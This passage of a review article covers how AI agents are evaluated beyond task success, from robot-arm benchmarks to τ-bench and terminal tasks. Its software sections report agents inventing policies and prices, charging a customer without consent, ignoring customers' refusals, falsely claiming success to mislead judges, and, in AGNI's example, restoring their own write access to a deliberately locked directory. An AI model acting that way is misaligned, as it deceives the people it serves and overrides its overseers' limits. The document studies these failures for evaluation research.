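|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard LIBERO) | 76.5% | 97.5% | 96.75% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Background textures | 34.8% | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 74.2% | 90.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 68.6% | 83.9% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 76.9% | 65.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 3.5% | 68.4% | 60.8% |
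| All altered tasks | 15.6% | 78.4% | 80.03% |

Newer models have closed much of the gap. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports a still higher 82.5% on the altered tasks, against 99.0% on the standard ones. Models with similar totals can have different weaknesses. ABot-M0 handles sensor noise better than SimpleMemVLA but does worse with a moved camera. Ma and colleagues caution that the seven kinds of change are not equally difficult, and that one episode per altered task doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds.

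A high score on LIBERO-Plus doesn't mean that a model has stopped relying on familiar positions. π0.5 scores about 86% there but only 21% when objects trade places in LIBERO-PRO. Tang and colleagues explain that LIBERO-Plus mainly changes what the model observes. For example, if only the lighting changes, the movement from the demonstrations still works.

LIBERO-Pro2.0 adds changes during the episode, which lowered the success rates of 17 models by an average of 26.5 percentage points and changed the models' ranking. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8% vs. 93.3%) but less often when conditions changed mid-episode (70.1% vs. 73.8%). LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of episodes when the object's destination was moved before the episode, and in 29% when it was moved during the episode.

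### Reinforcement learning or more varied demonstrations

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model, on LIBERO without any demonstrations. At each step, the model receives camera images, reasons in text and outputs the next position of the gripper. An episode earns a reward R of 1 if the model completes the task and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm runs a group of episodes from the same starting state and gives each one the score

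advantage = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group + ε)

where ε is a small constant. It then makes the choices in episodes with a positive advantage more likely. All the successful episodes in a group get the same advantage, so this score doesn't favour a direct route over a wasteful one.

Training raised the model's success rate on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. The table compares it with π0.5 and with Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA.

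| Test | π0.5 | RageVLA | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it learned | Imitation | Imitation, with rearranged scenes | Reinforcement learning |
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 96% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | Not reported | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | 20.8% | 59% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task | 0.75% (26% in the rerun) | 52% | 57.4% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning does worse than π0.5 on the standard tasks but much better when the arm has to move differently. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. RageVLA complicates this explanation because it learned by imitation and did about as well on both LIBERO-PRO tests.

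RageVLA trained on 132,610 simulated demonstrations, most with objects moved and turned at random, so repeating one movement would rarely have worked. A model trained by imitation therefore need not ignore where things are. A model has little reason to learn to look for an object that is always in the same place, as with the coin in CoinRun. Tang and colleagues' model had to generalize further, because it had not trained on rearranged scenes.

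It also completed 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot after further training in simulation. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

Some systems do even better on moved objects by having a language model write a program for each task. *SCOPE* (2026) succeeded in 97% to 100% of episodes on each of ten such tasks. ASPIRE, another system of this kind, scored 92% to 100%, but it first debugs its programs on practice layouts, so its test is not zero-shot.

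### Wrong choices and clumsy movements

If a model's success rate falls when an object moves, the model must have depended on something about the old layout. The fall doesn't show which choice went wrong, or whether any did, because a trial counts as the same failure whether the arm went for the wrong object, went to the wrong place for the right one, or reached the right one and failed to grip it.

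Moving objects tests a robot arm's motor skill as well as its decisions, and there is evidence of failures in both. Jiang and colleagues' models could grasp objects but picked up the wrong one. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) scored whether a robot was attempting the right thing separately from whether it succeeded. Most of the models built on pretrained vision-language models attempted the right thing in 80% to 100% of cases but succeeded far less often. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *APT* that, in one group of tasks with swapped objects, their model usually followed the instruction but sometimes failed to avoid obstacles.

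The best way to tell a bad choice from a lack of skill is to leave every object in place and change only which one the instruction asks for. If the arm has already picked up each object in these positions, going to the wrong one is a bad choice. Swapping two objects is also informative if researchers record which one the arm approaches. Moving a single object to a new place is less informative, because the arm has to make an unfamiliar movement even if it has chosen correctly.

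*Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) scores the robot's choice directly. In its two tasks, a landmark word in the instruction tells the robot which of two bowls to pick up, and the bowl it comes within 10 cm of counts as its choice. When the researchers replaced the landmark word with a synonym, the robot approached the correct bowl. It rarely did so when they used a made-up word, so it was not just going to that bowl by habit. The paper concludes that the synonym's meaning affected which bowl the robot chose but not whether it completed the task. The study covers only one model, but the same measurement would work for any model choosing between two objects.

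Singh and Kanjilal tested whether RageVLA uses the list of object positions that its detection component provides. When they shuffled the positions in this list and left the camera images unchanged, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A model that replayed memorized movements would have been unaffected, so RageVLA was evidently using the positions.

### Deciding that a task is done

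In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) assess a different kind of decision, namely whether an agent correctly judges that it has finished. They tested general-purpose models on 22 long tasks with simulated robot arms, with five runs of each and widely varying starting positions. Each task has several subtasks. To set up a laboratory machine, for example, the agent must place a plate, close the lid, secure the latch and turn a knob. It can retry as often as its budget allows, but the episode ends once it declares the task done.

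The researchers count two kinds of decision. The first is ending an episode in the belief that the task is done, which is wrong if the task is unfinished. The second is leaving a subtask that involves a single named object for another subtask, which is wrong if the first one is unfinished. Then

subtask verification accuracy = correct decisions of both kinds / all decisions of both kinds

Episodes don't count if they run out of budget or the agent reports that it cannot finish. The agents used either plain colour and depth images or VIA, an interactive 3D view of the scene. In the table, success is the share of subtasks completed.

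| Agent and interface | Success | Wrongly ended episodes | Subtasks left unfinished | Verification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, VIA | 14.0% | 15 of 24 | 58 of 77 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, VIA | 30.3% | 34 of 57 | 37 of 73 | 45.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, images | 36.8% | 24 of 53 | 56 of 95 | 45.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, VIA | 43.6% | 26 of 64 | 24 of 75 | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, images | 48.3% | 25 of 66 | 70 of 118 | 48.4% |
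| GPT-6 Astra, VIA | 49.8% | 20 of 60 | 50 of 105 | 57.6% |

Accuracy generally rises with success, but not always. Astra with plain images completed more subtasks than Fable with VIA, but its accuracy was almost 16 points lower, a gap that sampling error would not easily explain. The 6-point difference between Fable and Astra when both used VIA could be due to chance.

A departure counts as wrong whenever the subtask is unfinished, even if leaving was sensible. An agent with little budget left may do better to switch from a difficult subtask to an easier one. The wrongly ended episodes are clearer mistakes, because the agent treated the task as finished and lost any chance to continue.

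Sharma and colleagues also classified failed subtasks by cause. The agent had misunderstood the scene in only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks. Most of the other failures came from a poor approach, such as an unworkable grasp, or from imprecise execution. For example, if a beam had to be within 0.6 mm of its target sideways, a miss of a few millimetres provisionally counted as a precision failure. A person or an AI model then checked the label. When Sol retried after a wrong approach, it chose a wrong approach again in 76% of retries, compared with 38% for Fable with VIA. The retries therefore show differences in how well the agents chose an approach, while the success rate also reflects differences in precision.

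Verification accuracy also depends partly on skill. An agent that declares every task done without checking is right whenever it succeeds, so its accuracy rises as its motor skill improves. For example, when Sharma and colleagues gave Astra a recording of one successful episode for each of five tasks, the number of trials it solved rose from 19 to 32 out of 50, but the number that ended in a false claim of success stayed at 12.

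Assuming every solved trial ended with a declaration of success, the share of declarations that were correct rose from 61% to 73%, although Astra made just as many false ones. The share of failed trials that ended in a false declaration rose from 39% to 67% because far fewer ran out of budget.

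## Language-model choices scored against an ideal agent

Sharma and colleagues could check whether a robot agent was right to stop, but not whether each of its movements was the best available. In a small enough world, a program can calculate the best action at every step. Researchers have recently scored language models against these best actions in grids, a puzzle game and mazes.

### Every move in a grid

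In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time (up, down, left or right). The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, with a wall density between 0 (open floor) and 1 (a maze without loops). The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

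*Per-action accuracy* is the share of moves in a run that are optimal, meaning they lie on a shortest path to the goal. Unlike choice accuracy, it counts every step, including those along a corridor with no forks.

Accuracy fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 67% in mazes without loops. It also fell with distance to the goal, but once the researchers controlled for size and density, distance mattered mainly in the two largest sizes. Part of the drop with density occurs because denser grids offer fewer optimal moves. If the goal lies up and to the right on open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random move is right half the time, while a maze without loops has only one optimal move at each position. The researchers had to use the model's low reasoning setting because it otherwise failed to finish its reasoning in large, dense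 grids.

Their second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often the agent takes each action in a square (P) with how often an optimal policy would (Q), assuming that policy splits its choices evenly among equally good actions:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is entropy, which is 0 bits if the agent always takes the same action and 1 bit if it splits its choices evenly between two actions. The divergence is 0 if P and Q match and 1 if they have no action in common. The divergence rose with grid size and density.

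The divergence can rank agents misleadingly when several actions are equally good. Suppose up and right are both optimal and an agent always goes up. Its accuracy is 100%, but its divergence is 0.31 bits. If only up is optimal and an agent goes up 80% of the time, its accuracy is 80% and its divergence is only 0.11 bits. The estimate of P is also rough, since it comes from ten runs. If the agent visits a square only once, it always appears to have a fixed preference there.

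### How accuracy relates to success

Arghal and colleagues also measured success rates but found that they provided no further insight. This is partly because the step limit, 1.5 times the shortest path, tends to make accuracy and success rise and fall together. Every move in these grids takes the agent one step closer to the goal, takes it one step further away, or runs into a wall. If the shortest path has 20 steps, the agent has 30, so it can take five steps in the wrong direction and five to undo them and still succeed with 83% accuracy. If it wastes its ten spare steps on walls instead, its accuracy is 67%, the lowest possible for a successful run. An agent that shuttles between two squares until it runs out of steps scores 50%.

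The two measures differed slightly in grids with an added key. The success and accuracy figures come from about 100 runs of each kind.

| Grid | Success rate | Per-action accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 98.7% |
| Key present but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Two equally short paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Same two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% |

With the useless key on one of two paths, success was 4 points lower and accuracy 2 points higher than without the key, but both differences could be due to chance. In the grid with a key and no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. Few of its moves in that grid were suboptimal, but 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. The agent in Keys and Chests, by contrast, had learned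 from its own rewards to collect keys.

Arghal and colleagues also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected average success or accuracy. If the original grids already varied in orientation, this is weak evidence that the agents handle all orientations equally well. An agent that is bad at moving left does worse in some reflected grids and better in others, so its average stays the same. The always-left agent's average would also stay the same if left and right were the best choice equally often. The size of the change in each grid would be more informative than the change in the average.

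### Maps inside the model

An agent that has misread the grid may choose a bad move that would be good if the grid were as it believes. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict what is in each square from the language model's internal activity. Their better probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

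The researchers then calculated the best moves on these decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence for this is limited. About 87% of the model's moves fit the real grid and 82.5% fit the decoded maps, so the maps are not a better account of its behaviour overall. An inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance, especially on open floor, where more moves count as right. The maps accounted for 88% of errors at a density of 0.2 and 37% in mazes without loops, which is consistent with some matches being due to chance. Scoring the same errors against maps decoded from other grids would show how many are.

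It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. When the researchers replaced internal activity at the positions the probes read from, one layer at a time, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all layers at once, at other positions in the text. Mini and colleagues had better evidence that their mouse used the activity that tracked the cheese, because replacing that activity often made the mouse turn a different way.

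### The locked chest

The best move in a grid fully visible to the agent depends only on where things are. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a game where the best move also depends on what the agent should believe. The agent has to open a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In the changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt looks the same in both worlds.

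If a share v of chests have changed, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a changed chest after k failures of the key:

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

Suppose v is 5%. The key always fails on a changed chest, which contributes 0.05 to the probability of failure. It fails on a normal chest a fifth of the time, which contributes 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. After one failure, the probability that the chest is changed is therefore 0.05/0.24, or 21%. If the agent has one attempt left, it should try the key again, because the key works with probability 0.79 × 0.8 = 63% and the hammer with probability 21%.

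| Failures of the key | Probability that the chest has changed | Key works next time | Hammer works next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

The hammer becomes the better choice when π is greater than 0.8 × (1 − π), or above about 44%. With v at 5%, the agent should switch after the second failure.

A success rate would barely show whether an agent follows this rule. An agent that never switches plays normal chests perfectly and loses only on changed ones, so its success rate is at most 5 percentage points below the ideal agent's.

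### Reading the probabilities exactly

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, each on 9 million transcripts of games of this kind with many different obstacles and tools. In each game, a scripted player switched tools after k failures with probability π(k). The researchers then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for clearing the obstacle and leaving the room in time.

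To measure a model's choices, they did not let it play and count what it did. A language model gives a probability to each next word, so the probability of an action such as "use hammer on chest" is the product of the probabilities of its words. From these they calculated the *switch probability*:

s(k) = p(hammer) / (p(hammer) + p(key))

Reading a move's probability directly from the model is important for measuring rare actions. If a model would switch once in 100,000 decisions, a thousand sampled games would probably contain no switches. Arghal and colleagues couldn't use this method because a reasoning model has usually chosen its move before it writes the answer, so the probability of that move is close to 1.

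For each rule and number of failures, each trained model faced the same 100 situations as the base model it came from, so any difference between the two comes from the reinforcement learning.

### From hedging to deciding

The base models closely matched the scripted player. With v at 5%, they gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, close to the correct beliefs of 21% and 57%. But an agent wins more games by always choosing the most likely option than by choosing in proportion to its beliefs. With one attempt left after two failures, an agent that always chooses the hammer wins 57% of games, while one that chooses it 57% of the time wins about 47%.

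Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to choose the better bet, whether or not that meant switching to the hammer. Training lowered the hammer's share of choices after one failure to 10% and raised its share after two failures to 77%. For chests that changed 30% of the time, switching is already better after one failure, and the hammer's share at that point rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the optimal policy. Although the models' choices improved, their probabilities matched the correct beliefs less well than before training.

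This did not happen when the models had rarely seen anyone switch in time. The researchers made new sets of games, mostly played by a late player who switched only after four failures. When 1 in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts. When 1 in 232 or fewer were switches, the models did not learn to switch in any of 90 runs, and training cut the small probability that the base models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half.

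The training algorithm explains much of this. It compares attempts at the same problem, as did the one Tang and colleagues used for their robot arm, so a group in which all attempts fail or all succeed provides no training signal. Before training, the researchers calculated how many groups should contain at least one timely switch that wins. A run with about 35 such groups expected had a 50% chance of learning to switch, compared with about 10% for 10 groups and 90% for 80.

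The number of attempts predicted the outcome less well. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did when they were in groups of 256. The larger groups cover only 400 problems, and if 5% of chests have changed, the hammer can win in only about 20 of them. When training went through those 400 problems eight times, all 10 runs learned to switch. With four to eight times the usual training, 15 of 20 runs that had started from the 1-in-232 games also learned to switch.

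Most runs learned to switch for all nine rules in the test or for none. One run learned to switch for a rule even though it had never tried the alternative tool on that rule during training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules share one mechanism, roughly "after the usual tool fails, try the other one", so a success with any rule strengthens that mechanism for all of them, but they have not looked inside the models to check. Changing the model size or algorithm details did not make attempts a better predictor than successful groups, although some changes raised the number of groups a run needed.

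### Switches that no one explained

In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) used an ideal agent to study why models fail. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B in 50 mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates. The models saw pictures of the whole maze but were not told what the objects did.

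A search program calculated the fewest actions needed from any state, including turns, pickups and switch flips. Each model could use up to three times that number from the start, and an episode ended early after 30 steps without a change in position, inventory or mechanisms. The researchers gave partial credit:

action progress = 1 − actions still needed / actions needed at the start

If a maze takes 40 actions to solve and the agent stops with 30 still needed, its progress is 0.25. The agent gets no credit for being next to the goal if a locked door separates them.

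The models solved 6 of 150 episodes and none of the 105 that had a switch and a gate. In 38 of those 105, a model stood on a working switch, where one action would have opened the gate. Across all episodes, the models opened 15 doors but flipped only 2 switches. Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models can use familiar objects but don't find out what unfamiliar ones do.

Poor perception is another possible explanation. In 15 other mazes, the models solved 27 of 45 episodes when they got a text description of the current state along with the picture, and 5 of 45 with the picture alone. The main test used only pictures so that models would have to infer the effects of their actions. Adding an explanation of every mechanism to the text version did not help (25 solved), so ignorance of the rules was apparently not the main obstacle there. Testing the same switch mazes with text would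 help separate the two explanations.

The models also got stuck in different ways. Claude ran into walls, Kimi returned to places it had already visited, and Qwen kept turning. In 41 of Claude's 46 failed episodes, collisions made up more than half of the last 30 actions. The stopping rule exaggerates this pattern, because it ends an episode only after 30 steps in which the agent has not moved. The figures therefore show which useless action Claude was repeating at the end, but not how common such actions were earlier.

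### Errors that cost little or nothing

Like choice accuracy, per-action accuracy counts small errors the same as large ones. If 14% of chests had changed, the hammer would work 45% of the time after one failure and the key 44%. Choosing the key would count as an error but reduce the chance of success by less than 1 percentage point.

In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) calculated the best order of checks for an agent that helps customers fix their phones, and ran it as a program that called Qwen3.8-27B only when needed. The program solved 102 of 114 tasks with that order and 97 with a random one. Qwen alone solved 31, and in 76 of its 83 failures it had handed the customer to a human while there was still something to try. A score that compared every action with the ideal order would penalise many harmless deviations as well as the early handoff, which usually lost the task.

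Accuracy can also count wrong moves that the agent never makes. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), language models wrote small neural networks to act as policies. The networks written by Kimi K3.1 Pro chose an optimal action in 98.9% of states on average, yet all of them achieved the best possible result from the start, because their errors did not affect it. Arghal and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only moves that the agent made, but if an agent gets stuck in one place, this method can count the same error many times.

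### Ideal agents outside small worlds

Results from these small worlds may not carry over to larger ones. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models have at most 85 million parameters and were trained only on their game. When the researchers tested OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, on the game, it switched less readily when the association between obstacle and tool was stronger, as they expected. But it won only 60% of games in the normal world, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not test whether reinforcement learning would change it in the same way. Arghal and colleagues showed their model the whole grid partly because it did badly when part of the grid was hidden, backtracking needlessly and walking into known dead ends.

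Many larger tasks also have no short list of actions that could be used to calculate an ideal choice. In the phone-support task, Vatsa and Eiers's program could determine what to do in 98% of the turns that Claude Opus 5.5 took. When a coding agent fixed bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, the program could do so in only 15% to 22% of turns, because most of the work was writing new code.

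## Software agents that succeed through wrong steps or in only one version of an app

When an agent books flights or edits a calendar, researchers can rarely calculate the best action at every step. They usually score only the result, with a program that compares the final state of a database, file or app with what the task requires. This takes little effort and lets the agent choose its own method, but an agent that misleads a customer along the way can still receive a full score.

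Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion* for cases where an agent reaches the correct final state but violates a procedure on the way. They looked for such cases in τ-bench, where a language model serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and has a written policy and tools for reading and changing records. τ-bench mainly compares the final database with the expected one.

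### Six checks on the procedure

Cao and colleagues multiply τ-bench's result (1 or 0) by the results of six further checks, each also 1 or 0, so an agent that completes the task but fails any check scores 0.

| Check | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Actions follow the policy | Changing a flight's destination when the policy forbids it |
| Statements about the policy are true | Inventing a 48-hour free cancellation period |
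| Claims match actions | Agreeing to cancel a booking but never doing it |
| Reported data match the records | Giving 5 pm as the departure time of an 11 pm flight |
| The agent respects the customer's wishes | Transferring a customer who has refused a transfer |
| The agent answers every question | Transferring a customer without answering first |

They tested three models, with four runs of each task.

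| | Counted successes | Successes without a violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

GPT-5 stayed first in both settings, but Mistral fell from second to third in the shop. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks in all four runs, but only 24% in all four runs without a violation.

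These shares don't show how often a customer would have been harmed, because misquoting a rule counts as much as taking money without permission. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk.

### An upgrade for $69

In one airline episode, a customer asked Mistral to upgrade a basic-economy booking. Without looking up any economy fares, the agent told him that he had paid $131 and that economy would cost an estimated $200, a difference of $69. The customer agreed to pay $69 from his gift card. The agent then made the upgrade, which brought the fare to $340, and the system took $209 from the card.

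The episode counted as a success because the task called for this upgrade and the agent made the customer's other changes correctly. The agent reported the $209 only after the payment. If the customer had set a limit of $100, the same steps would have produced a wrong final state.

Cao and colleagues also say the agent invented the $131, since the records show a payment of $161. But $340 minus $209 is $131, so the system seems to have used the same figure. The agent's clearer faults are that it made up the $200 and did not get consent to the real price.

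### How reliable the judge was

GPT-5 judged the steps, using the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. The researchers checked 150 randomly chosen errors that it reported and confirmed 89%. They also read all 131 airline successes that it marked as corrupt and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model.

These checks measure how often a reported violation was real, but not how many violations the judge missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which had the lowest share of violations. A second judge from another company would make that comparison more convincing.

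*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies the opposite problem, in which agents fail but claim success. It finds that confident wording systematically misled language-model judges. A judge therefore needs the tool records as well as the agent's account, and Cao and colleagues' judge had both.

### Valid alternatives

A check that requires one particular sequence of steps penalizes agents that find another good one. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) therefore reject scoring agents by how closely they match a human demonstration. Cao and colleagues' six checks mostly avoid the problem, because any sequence passes if it is consistent with the policy, the records and the customer's wishes.

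However, their judge was given the expected solution, which may have biased it against other methods. One of their tests of the judge has a similar weakness. It counts an action reported as "unnecessary" as a confirmed error if the action isn't on the expected list, but a valid alternative wouldn't be on that list either.

Checking only the final state can also mark valid solutions as failures. In another episode, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a non-refundable ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new flight for $186, which she accepted. The policy allowed this, but τ-bench required an unchanged database, so the booking would have failed the check. The run passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before GPT-5 could book the flight. GPT-5 had also tried to transfer her to a human after she had refused a transfer, which was wrong whether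 or not it should have booked the flight.

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) scores reaching the goal separately from acting correctly. A safe refusal can count as correct, while a duplicate payment makes a run incorrect even if it reaches the goal. Some duplicates are not the agent's fault. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the agent may be unable to distinguish this from a failed payment that it should retry. No policy can then be right in both cases, as in the two identical-looking T-mazes. Interfaces designed to make retries safe reduced duplicate effects by 57 percentage points across three model families.

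### One task in eight versions of an app

Cao and colleagues measured choices while keeping the airline's and the shop's tools and rules the same. Ullrich and colleagues changed the configuration and mainly measured success. They built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, whose colours, fonts, text and data come from files. Researchers can edit these files to generate thousands of versions.

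Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in over 10,000 runs. The apps appeared in their default version and in versions with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read font, a German translation, or long, misleading or adversarial descriptions. A run succeeds only if the complete state of the apps matches the target, because an audit of agent benchmarks had shown that agents can exploit checks for a single expected change.

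Kimi-VL's average success ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. On one task, forwarding a message, Claude 4 Sonnet's reported success ranged from 75% to 20%, although the full results include a version in which it always succeeded. These percentages may come from very few runs. If they represent three successes in four runs and one in five, the difference could easily be due to chance.

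Results for UI-TARS, an agent that sees only screenshots, are stronger evidence. It removed a saved place from the map in 93% of runs in the default version and in none with the dark theme. Across all tasks, the dark theme cut its success rate from 41% to 5%. Claude's average varied much less with appearance, from 69% to 77%.

Qwen2.5-VL opened an app irrelevant to its task in 3% of cases in the default version, and in 40% to 45% of cases when descriptions were long or adversarial.

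### Why repeated runs in one version are not enough

Repeating a task in one version shows how much the results vary there, but not how much they would change in another version. If p is the success rate in a version and all versions are equally common, then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between versions

Repeated runs in a single version give a more precise success rate for that version, but they don't measure the variance between versions. When UI-TARS was asked to remove a saved place, it succeeded in 93% of runs in the default version, 100% in three other versions, 20% in one and 0% in the remaining three. The standard deviation of its results was 0.25 in the default version but 0.50 over all eight, and about 89% of the total variance was between versions.

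A low standard deviation is not always good, since an agent that always fails has a standard deviation of 0.

### Ten runs of the same task

An agent's results can vary considerably even when nothing in the environment changes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%.

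They then tested three possible causes: randomness, unclear instructions and varying plans. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan refined over two rounds | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

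Only Claude's drop after cosmetic changes was statistically significant. To test the effect of randomness within the agent, the researchers made three smaller models always choose the most likely next word. Two became more reliable and one became less reliable, but none became fully consistent.

Clarifying the instructions helped GPT-5 most. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clarifications using the program that scores each task, so some earlier failures may have come from reasonable interpretations of the instructions that the program did not accept.

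The plans drew on the agent's previous runs and on knowledge of which of them had succeeded. They helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The gains could come from the added information as well as greater consistency, so the experiment doesn't show what share of failures each cause explains.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

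### The same phone with different users' data

Two people's copies of the same app also contain different data, such as messages, songs and orders. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled ten phone apps with data for ten invented users. Six agents attempted 120 tasks per user. Half the tasks had the same target for every user, and the other half had a target from the user's own data.

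Average success per user ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%. With 720 runs per user, chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest of ten equally difficult users. The observed gap of 9.3 points is therefore only moderate evidence that the data mattered. Each agent succeeded in about half its runs but completed only 17% to 26% of tasks for all ten users. Part of that drop must also be due to chance, as OSWorld's repeated runs suggest. Running each task several times for the same user would show how much of it is.

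Park and colleagues also scored the intermediate steps. Agents' success rate on these steps was 12 percentage points lower on screens with user-dependent content than on screens that were the same for everyone. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because finding one post in a long list is harder than pressing a standard button. But many of the failures were clearly wrong choices, such as opening a post with a similar title instead of scrolling to the one the user had named.

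The researchers then trained one agent by comparing its attempts at the same task for pairs of users and rewarding the steps that succeeded. For users it had not trained on, its success rate rose from 55.1% to 64.5%, and the share of tasks it completed for all ten users rose from 20.0% to 27.5%.

### Changing what a successful strategy relied on

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest study of both task success and agents' choices in changed configurations. Its system, AGNI, starts with a task that an agent has completed by typing commands in a terminal. It looks for a condition the successful run relied on, such as permission to write to a directory, and changes the environment so that the condition no longer holds. The instruction and the final check stay the same. AGNI keeps the new task only if the old solution fails and an adapted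 one works.

The researchers measured success on 140 pairs of original and changed tasks. They also used a language model to assess, for each run on the changed tasks, whether the agent recognised the change, diagnosed it and revised its strategy.

| | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on original tasks | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| Success on changed tasks | 74.5% | 35.5% |
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
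| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok noticed the change equally often, but Grok was much less likely to work out what was wrong and try something else. If nearly all successful runs included a revision, about 96% of GPT-5.5's revised runs succeeded and about 75% of Grok's, which is close to each model's success rate on the original tasks. Grok's failures after revising therefore seem to reflect an ordinary lack of skill. In its other failed runs, it didn't change its approach.

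When Singh and colleagues told the agents what had changed, but not what to do about it, the agents recovered an average of 72% of the success they had lost. Training also helped, especially when it included changed tasks. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised the success of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 36% to 57% on original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on changed ones. When half of the training tasks were changed versions of the other half, its success reached 60% on original tasks and 29% on changed ones.

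In this study, GPT-5.5 generated the changes, judged the runs, and had to solve each changed task at least once for AGNI to keep it. This could favour GPT-5.5 in the comparison with Grok, although Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the changed tasks about as often as GPT-5.5 did.

AGNI accepts any recovery that completes the original task, so valid alternatives don't count as failures. But this can be too lenient. The researchers give the example of an agent that finds a directory has become read-only and restores its own write access. If an administrator had locked the directory on purpose, that agent would pass AGNI's final check by breaking a rule. Adding a written policy to the changed tasks, as in τ-bench, would make such cases detectable.

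## How to report both measures

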